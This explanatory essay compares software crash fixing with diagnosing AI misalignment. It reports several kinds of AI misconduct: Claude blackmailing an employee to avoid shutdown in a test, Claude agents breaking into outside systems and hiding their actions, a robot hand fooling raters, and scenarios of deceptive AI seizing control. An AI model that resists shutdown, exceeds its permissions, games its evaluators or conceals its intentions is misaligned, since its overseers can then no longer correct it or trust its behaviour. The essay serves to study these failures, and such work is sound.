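Some researchers look for the cause inside the model instead. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in OpenAI's models, where training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

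The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject or style. They chose the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most on their test questions. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model started to misbehave, and kept the ten with the most effect.

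The most powerful feature, called "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text when a morally dubious character is speaking. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it reduced bad behaviour in the models trained on bad advice.

A possible explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. A villain would give people dangerous car advice, so training on such advice may make the model more likely to imitate villains in general, including those who rob banks.

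Wang and colleagues found that the feature could also give an early warning. When they mixed correct and incorrect health advice, the model began to misbehave in their tests once 25% of the answers were incorrect, but the feature was already more active at 5%.

They acknowledge that this investigation was relatively easy, because they already knew about the behaviour, could readily reproduce it, and only had to compare the model before and after a short round of training. A company that receives an unexplained complaint about a finished model has none of these advantages.

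Finding the feature also doesn't explain where the villain came from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature could raise the share of misaligned answers to 62%. When they traced the features to a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Nautiyal points out that this correlation doesn't prove those stories caused the behaviour.

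Rewards can produce a villainous persona even when nobody shows the model a bad answer. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers in one field. The model became misaligned in other fields as well, and a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. OpenAI also attributed the flattery of one version of GPT-4o to a reward, but it had changed several things at once, so that diagnosis is less certain.

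### When the cause is something missing

Removing examples one by one cannot reveal that the training data lacked something. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) believe such a gap explains why Claude 4 models sometimes tried to blackmail an employee in a fictional test. In the test, Claude handled a company's email and learned that the employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair.

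The researchers considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally encouraged this, either in the part meant to make Claude behave well or in the part meant to make it more capable. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training for good behaviour, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test Claude could take actions by itself. They think the model, with nothing to guide it, treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in science fiction might do.

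Three findings support this explanation. The model behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs helped, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Further reinforcement learning also improved the model's behaviour, which would be odd if that training had caused the problem.

This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Good stories might counteract a tendency that had another cause, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

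### Fixing the test or fixing the model

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy. They generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, collected answers in which the AI behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried other kinds of training data. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of test, including the one about blackmail. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

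| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice data, a person described their own ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice without taking any action itself. Although this data was quite unlike the test, it worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test.

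The more important difference appeared elsewhere. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Anthropic had also used test-like dilemmas to train one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the broader methods. (The two models differ in other ways as well, so the training may not explain the whole gap.)

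A narrow fix like this can be worse than it looks, because the model still has the tendency but the test no longer detects it. Similarly, a patch that only hides a bug stops the crash reports.

Broader training can have lasting effects. In another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

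However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that training models to behave as their developers intend (alignment training) often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic. They are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some training carries over to some new situations, mostly in experiments on older models, and warned that their tests could not cover every situation. Lindsey's statement is a reason not to assume that the next fix will carry over as well as the advice data did.

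### Why retraining is not like a patch

To fix Ruth's footnote bug, a programmer changes line 88, repeats the steps that caused the crash and checks that Word keeps running. Regression tests, which repeat old checks after every change, can show whether the patch has broken anything else they cover. The programmer can also look up which other parts of Word use that line. Patches still go wrong, as Firefox's recurring crashes and Anthropic's deletion bug show, but most of Word's code stays unchanged.

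Retraining adjusts parameters that the model uses for all kinds of questions, so nobody can list in advance which answers will change. Small differences in the training data can also have large effects. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution better, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%. They say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

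The same training can have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training after first training each on different documents about how it should behave, and the models ended up with different values. A set of training examples that corrects one model may therefore not correct a later one, whereas a patch that works on one copy of Word 2003 should work on every other copy.

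Checking the result takes longer too, because the model's answers are partly random. Suppose the chatbot gets Ruth's question wrong once in 1,000 tries, and the company retrains it. One correct answer afterwards is almost no evidence that the retraining worked. To be 95% confident that the new model fails less than once in 1,000 tries, the company would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and that would test only one question about one lease.

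### A wrong setting and a bad habit

Some AI failures have one cause in the surrounding software and another in the model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left it connected.

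Correcting the setting would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute provides some support for this. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions, a tendency that no correction to the settings would have removed.

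Lindsey points out that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The model's written reasoning may become less useful for this, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. An investigator may then have very little evidence of why an agent acted, even with a complete record of what it did.

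### Repairs that don't need a diagnosis

Retraining does have an advantage over a patch, because it can correct a whole class of behaviour at once, while a patch to Word's footnotes will not fix its spelling checker. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after learning to write insecure code, and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead, which had nothing to do with programming, reduced them to 0.5%.

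The model trained on health advice, however, was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject had mainly suppressed the wider misbehaviour.

AI may also make such repairs much faster to develop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

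These results are more encouraging than those for test-like dilemmas because the improvements carried over to different tests. But researchers already had good benchmarks for the failures the agents worked on, so the agents could see whether an attempt had helped. That isn't possible for a failure no one has recognised.

Once a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has a better model, it can replace the old one for all its users within about a day, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Many Windows computers, by contrast, went months without Microsoft's emergency fix of 2008. Running the model on its own servers had also let OpenAI give the fault to all its users. The developer of a model like OLMo, which people can download and run themselves, has no way to replace their copies.

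Companies can also limit the harm from a fault they can't explain. They can block dangerous answers with a filter or instruct the model to avoid an unwanted behavior. OpenAI used new instructions to counter sycophancy, much as Firefox's engineers reduced the browser's out-of-memory crashes without confirming their cause.

Such measures have side effects and gaps. Claude Code's word limit was an instruction meant to correct Opus 4.7's tendency to write too much, but it also made the model's code worse. Filters protect people only while they are switched on. In the four break-ins, Claude was running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models, as is normal in such tests.

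Developers can fix a fault without diagnosing it by going back to an earlier version that didn't have it. This worked for sycophancy, because the previous GPT-4o had flattered people less. It probably wouldn't have worked for blackmail. If the cause was a lack of training for situations where Claude could act by itself, earlier versions presumably lacked that training too.

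## What if the worst failure leaves no chance to fix it?

Going back to an earlier version of a program works only if somebody can still do it. Crash reporting depends on this assumption. Ruth restarts her computer, Microsoft's programmers come to work the next day, and most people who use Word get the fix before they run into the bug. On July 19, 2024, part of this assumption failed for millions of computers.

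### Seventy-eight minutes

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so if that part crashes, the whole computer crashes too. At 04:09 UTC that Friday, CrowdStrike sent out a small file with new patterns for Falcon to look for, and computers that loaded it began to crash. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected machines belonged to organisations that run critical services.

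CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a feature the company added in February, which was supposed to compare 21 pieces of information with each pattern. The code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier pattern, including the ones used in testing, accepted any value for the 21st piece, so Falcon never tried to read it. When one of the July patterns required a specific value, Falcon tried to read the missing piece from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new patterns before release missed the problem because it was written to expect 21 pieces.

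Crash reports could not have revealed this bug in advance, because it caused no failures until the new file arrived. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on a program's failure rate assumes that people keep using the program in the same way, but here a single file changed that for everyone at once.

Crash reports didn't help the computers already hit, either. Falcon starts while Windows is still loading so that it can catch malicious software that also starts then. A computer with the bad file could therefore crash each time it restarted, before it had downloaded the corrected one. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) gave customers a workaround for machines that were "unable to stay online" long enough to receive the change. Windows also has to restart successfully before it can report a kernel crash.

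The reports were still useful for diagnosis. In *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), Microsoft identified the crashes by their distinctive stack trace and confirmed CrowdStrike's account of the error. Not every device that crashed sent a report, because Microsoft collects only a sample, and only from customers who agree to share them.

The CrowdStrike outage was a mild case because people could repair the computers. By July 29, about 99% as many Windows installations of Falcon were online as in the week before the update, and that number normally varies by about 1%. CrowdStrike also began to release files like the faulty one in stages, as it already did with new versions of Falcon. If the company had sent the file to 10,000 computers first and waited an hour, the bug would have crashed 10,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

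A staged release works by keeping the first failure small. Some researchers argue that the most dangerous AI failure could not be kept small this way.

### The argument for a single try

The best-known version of this concern comes from Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about AI for decades. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of thinking. At some point such a system may become capable of killing everyone. Yudkowsky calls the first time people run a system that capable the "first critical try". Researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but if this one has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

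Yudkowsky doesn't claim the problem is impossible to solve. He thinks researchers with a century and unlimited retries would work out which ideas were good, as they do in other sciences.

The argument has four premises, three of which deny something that crash reporting needs:

| Premise | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build an AI that could overpower humanity | – |
| The first real opportunity to do so arises once, so there is no series of such failures to count | Frequency |
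| The worst tendencies do not appear in weaker systems, or the AI conceals them | Visibility |
| If the AI does overpower humanity, nobody can correct it afterwards | Recovery |

If all four are true, developers' methods must work on the first such AI without having been tested in the conditions that matter most. Concluding that the methods will fail requires a further claim, that what works on weaker systems is unlikely to carry over to this one. Most of the disagreement is about that claim.

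*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to doubt that problems will show up early. An AI might behave well in order to deceive its developers. Suppose 20 alignment problems appear one after another as AI becomes more capable. Nobody has measured where deception comes in that order, but Yudkowsky guesses, for illustration, that it is somewhere in the middle. About ten problems would then first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their developers. Some problems may also appear only when an AI has a real opportunity, because it can't seriously consider whether to seize control until it could succeed.

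Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which divides the history of AI into Before and After the point at which it could kill us. The book's online supplement, quoted in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), compares passing that point to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make Bob the pretend dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to judge his daughters before giving them power over him.

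Researchers could try to convince an AI in a laboratory that its opportunity was real. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this depends on an untested theory of how the AI thinks, and that its thinking may change as it becomes more capable. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time, as with some space probes, but say this takes a deeper understanding than AI researchers have.

### Paying programmers to remove error messages

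Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is more interested in the ordinary ways trial and error can break down. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a hypothetical software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon learn to leave the messages out, so the software fails as often as before, but silently. Deleting every assert in Word would have lowered Microsoft's crash counts in a similar way.

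Wentworth thinks training AI on people's ratings does the same thing. It corrects the mistakes people notice and rewards the ones they overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover in front of it, which made the person watching think it had succeeded. Problems can also be slow to appear. A short laboratory test of leaded petrol would not have shown what decades of exposure did to people.

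Wentworth concludes that researchers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should concentrate on the cases in which trial and error doesn't work. Where it does work, companies will fix the problems anyway, because customers complain about them. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't show that those cases are likely. A commenter objected that trial and error doesn't have to either work or fail, since a method can fix some problems and hide others. Ratings might then improve our chances up to a point and become harmful only if developers relied on them too heavily. Wentworth answered that companies would use ratings with or without the help of alignment researchers. Wentworth also thinks it close to certain that trial and error alone will fail, but admits that this belief rests mainly on intuitions drawn from examples like these.

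### What weaker systems can teach

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) is the most detailed early reply to Yudkowsky. Christiano, who also works on alignment, accepts that there may be only one critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with being unable to learn anything beforehand.

Christiano's first reason for optimism is that dangerous abilities should appear gradually. Developers train AI to do impressive things, so training works against any system that holds back. An AI that can design something slightly less impressive should therefore appear before one that can design a devastating technology. This seems right about abilities, but it is less reassuring about intentions, because an AI could do excellent work and still conceal what it would do with more power.

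Researchers can also provoke bad behaviour on purpose. Yudkowsky worries that deception will hide every problem that comes after it. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. In his view, the other problems hardly matter unless researchers solve deception, and solving it would let them see those problems and work on them.

Finally, developers can keep training a weak system as it improves, so that its good behaviour has to survive only small steps rather than one huge leap.

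Christiano nevertheless concedes that an AI catastrophe might well look like a sudden coup, with little chance to resist. He also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time, and that there may never be a warning that everyone accepts.

The same dispute continued after the 2025 book. In the discussion of *A non-review*, an alignment researcher predicted that if AI development ends badly, it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all". AI agents already do short programming tasks and will take on longer and more important ones, so by the time they could seize power, they will have had years of opportunities to misbehave on a smaller scale. To go unnoticed, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

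Critics answered that an AI with bad intentions has a good reason to wait until it can win. Developers can improve their monitoring after every failure they catch, but they can't find out whether it catches a real takeover attempt until one is possible. One participant thought a warning might still come, because an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might try even with a 10% chance of success.

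Yudkowsky and Soares also expect accidents involving weaker AI. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" (a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human). *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the same site, adds that a warning is useless to people who don't know what to do about it. Its example is the company that built Titan, the tourist submersible that imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard.

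How much the gradual path helps is still a matter of opinion. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay making a similar case for doom, personally estimated that three years of work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. Lawfare's review of the book called its thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

### Two companies with the same good news

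I've told this as a dispute about speed and secrecy, but underneath it is a dispute about causes.

The alignment researcher in the 2025 discussion described a series of problems, each much like the one before, so that solving the first ten helps with the eleventh. A critic described problems A, B and C, followed by a quite different problem D. Fixing minor failures makes a catastrophe less likely if they have the same causes, but otherwise developers could fix thousands of them without reducing that risk.

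Imagine two companies, each with AI agents that exceed their permissions a total of 10,000 times a year, usually with trivial results. Each company also faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe that year. Both retrain their agents, and minor incidents fall to 100 a year at each company.

At the first company, every incident comes from a habit of ignoring limits that get in the way of a task. About one incident in a million happens where it can cause a catastrophe, so 10,000 incidents produce a 1% risk. At the second company, the minor incidents come from misread instructions, while the risk of catastrophe comes from agents that would seize control if they were sure they would succeed.

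| | Minor incidents before | Minor incidents after | Risk of catastrophe before | Risk of catastrophe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Separate causes | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1% |

The two companies would see the same improvement in their incident counts. Even the first company couldn't calculate its remaining risk, because it has never had a catastrophe and so can't know that the ratio is one in a million. If retraining had only taught its agents to hide 99% of the incidents, its risk would still be 1%.

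### Mines, airlines and a refinery

Safety engineers have argued about the same question for almost a century. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by preventing small accidents. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check the figures. Even a correct ratio wouldn't prove the companies right, since an office could eliminate paper cuts without making a fire any less likely.

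Later evidence is mixed. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used records from more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites where less serious injuries were more common were also more likely to have a death. Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. Fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change the result of such a comparison, and careful airlines may report more incidents.

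The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 suggests how both results could be right. It killed 15 people, a year after the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were under control. Injury rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, whereas the explosion happened because workers overfilled a tower and flammable liquid erupted from a vent stack.

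But the US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released clouds of flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, without an explosion. Those releases had much the same cause as the disaster, so counting them would have been far more informative than counting injuries. Similarly, the failed attacks that Microsoft found in crash reports in 2008 were a good warning because they used the same flaw as the successful ones.

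It isn't always obvious which failures belong together. TechSpot reported that in April 2024, three months before the Windows outage, a CrowdStrike update crashed servers running Debian, a version of Linux, and they would not restart. Few people noticed, and CrowdStrike took weeks to explain the cause. The two bugs were different, so fixing the first did not prevent the second. A broader review of how the company tested and released updates might have helped with both, though one earlier incident isn't enough evidence that it would have.

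### Which AI failures are like the vapour clouds?

Some AI failures that look unrelated share a cause. The "toxic persona" feature, for example, linked bad car advice to bank robbery. Anthropic partly blamed its models' break-ins on a willingness to do harm for a narrow task, and that willingness could plausibly lead to much worse results in a more capable system. These findings favour Christiano's side.

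Other findings support Yudkowsky's view. Training Claude on dilemmas similar to those in a test made it fail the test less often, but much of the problem remained. Some of the agents that misbehaved in 2026 also hid what they had done. They were caught, which shows that weaker systems do give warnings, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

None of these systems could have overpowered humanity, so their failures don't test the point on which the two sides disagree. But developers can examine why each minor failure happened as well as how often. The agent that downloaded the hospital data went ahead despite its own written doubts, which is a much better reason to worry about what a stronger model with the same habit would do. If it had only misread the page, we could infer little about more capable systems from the incident.
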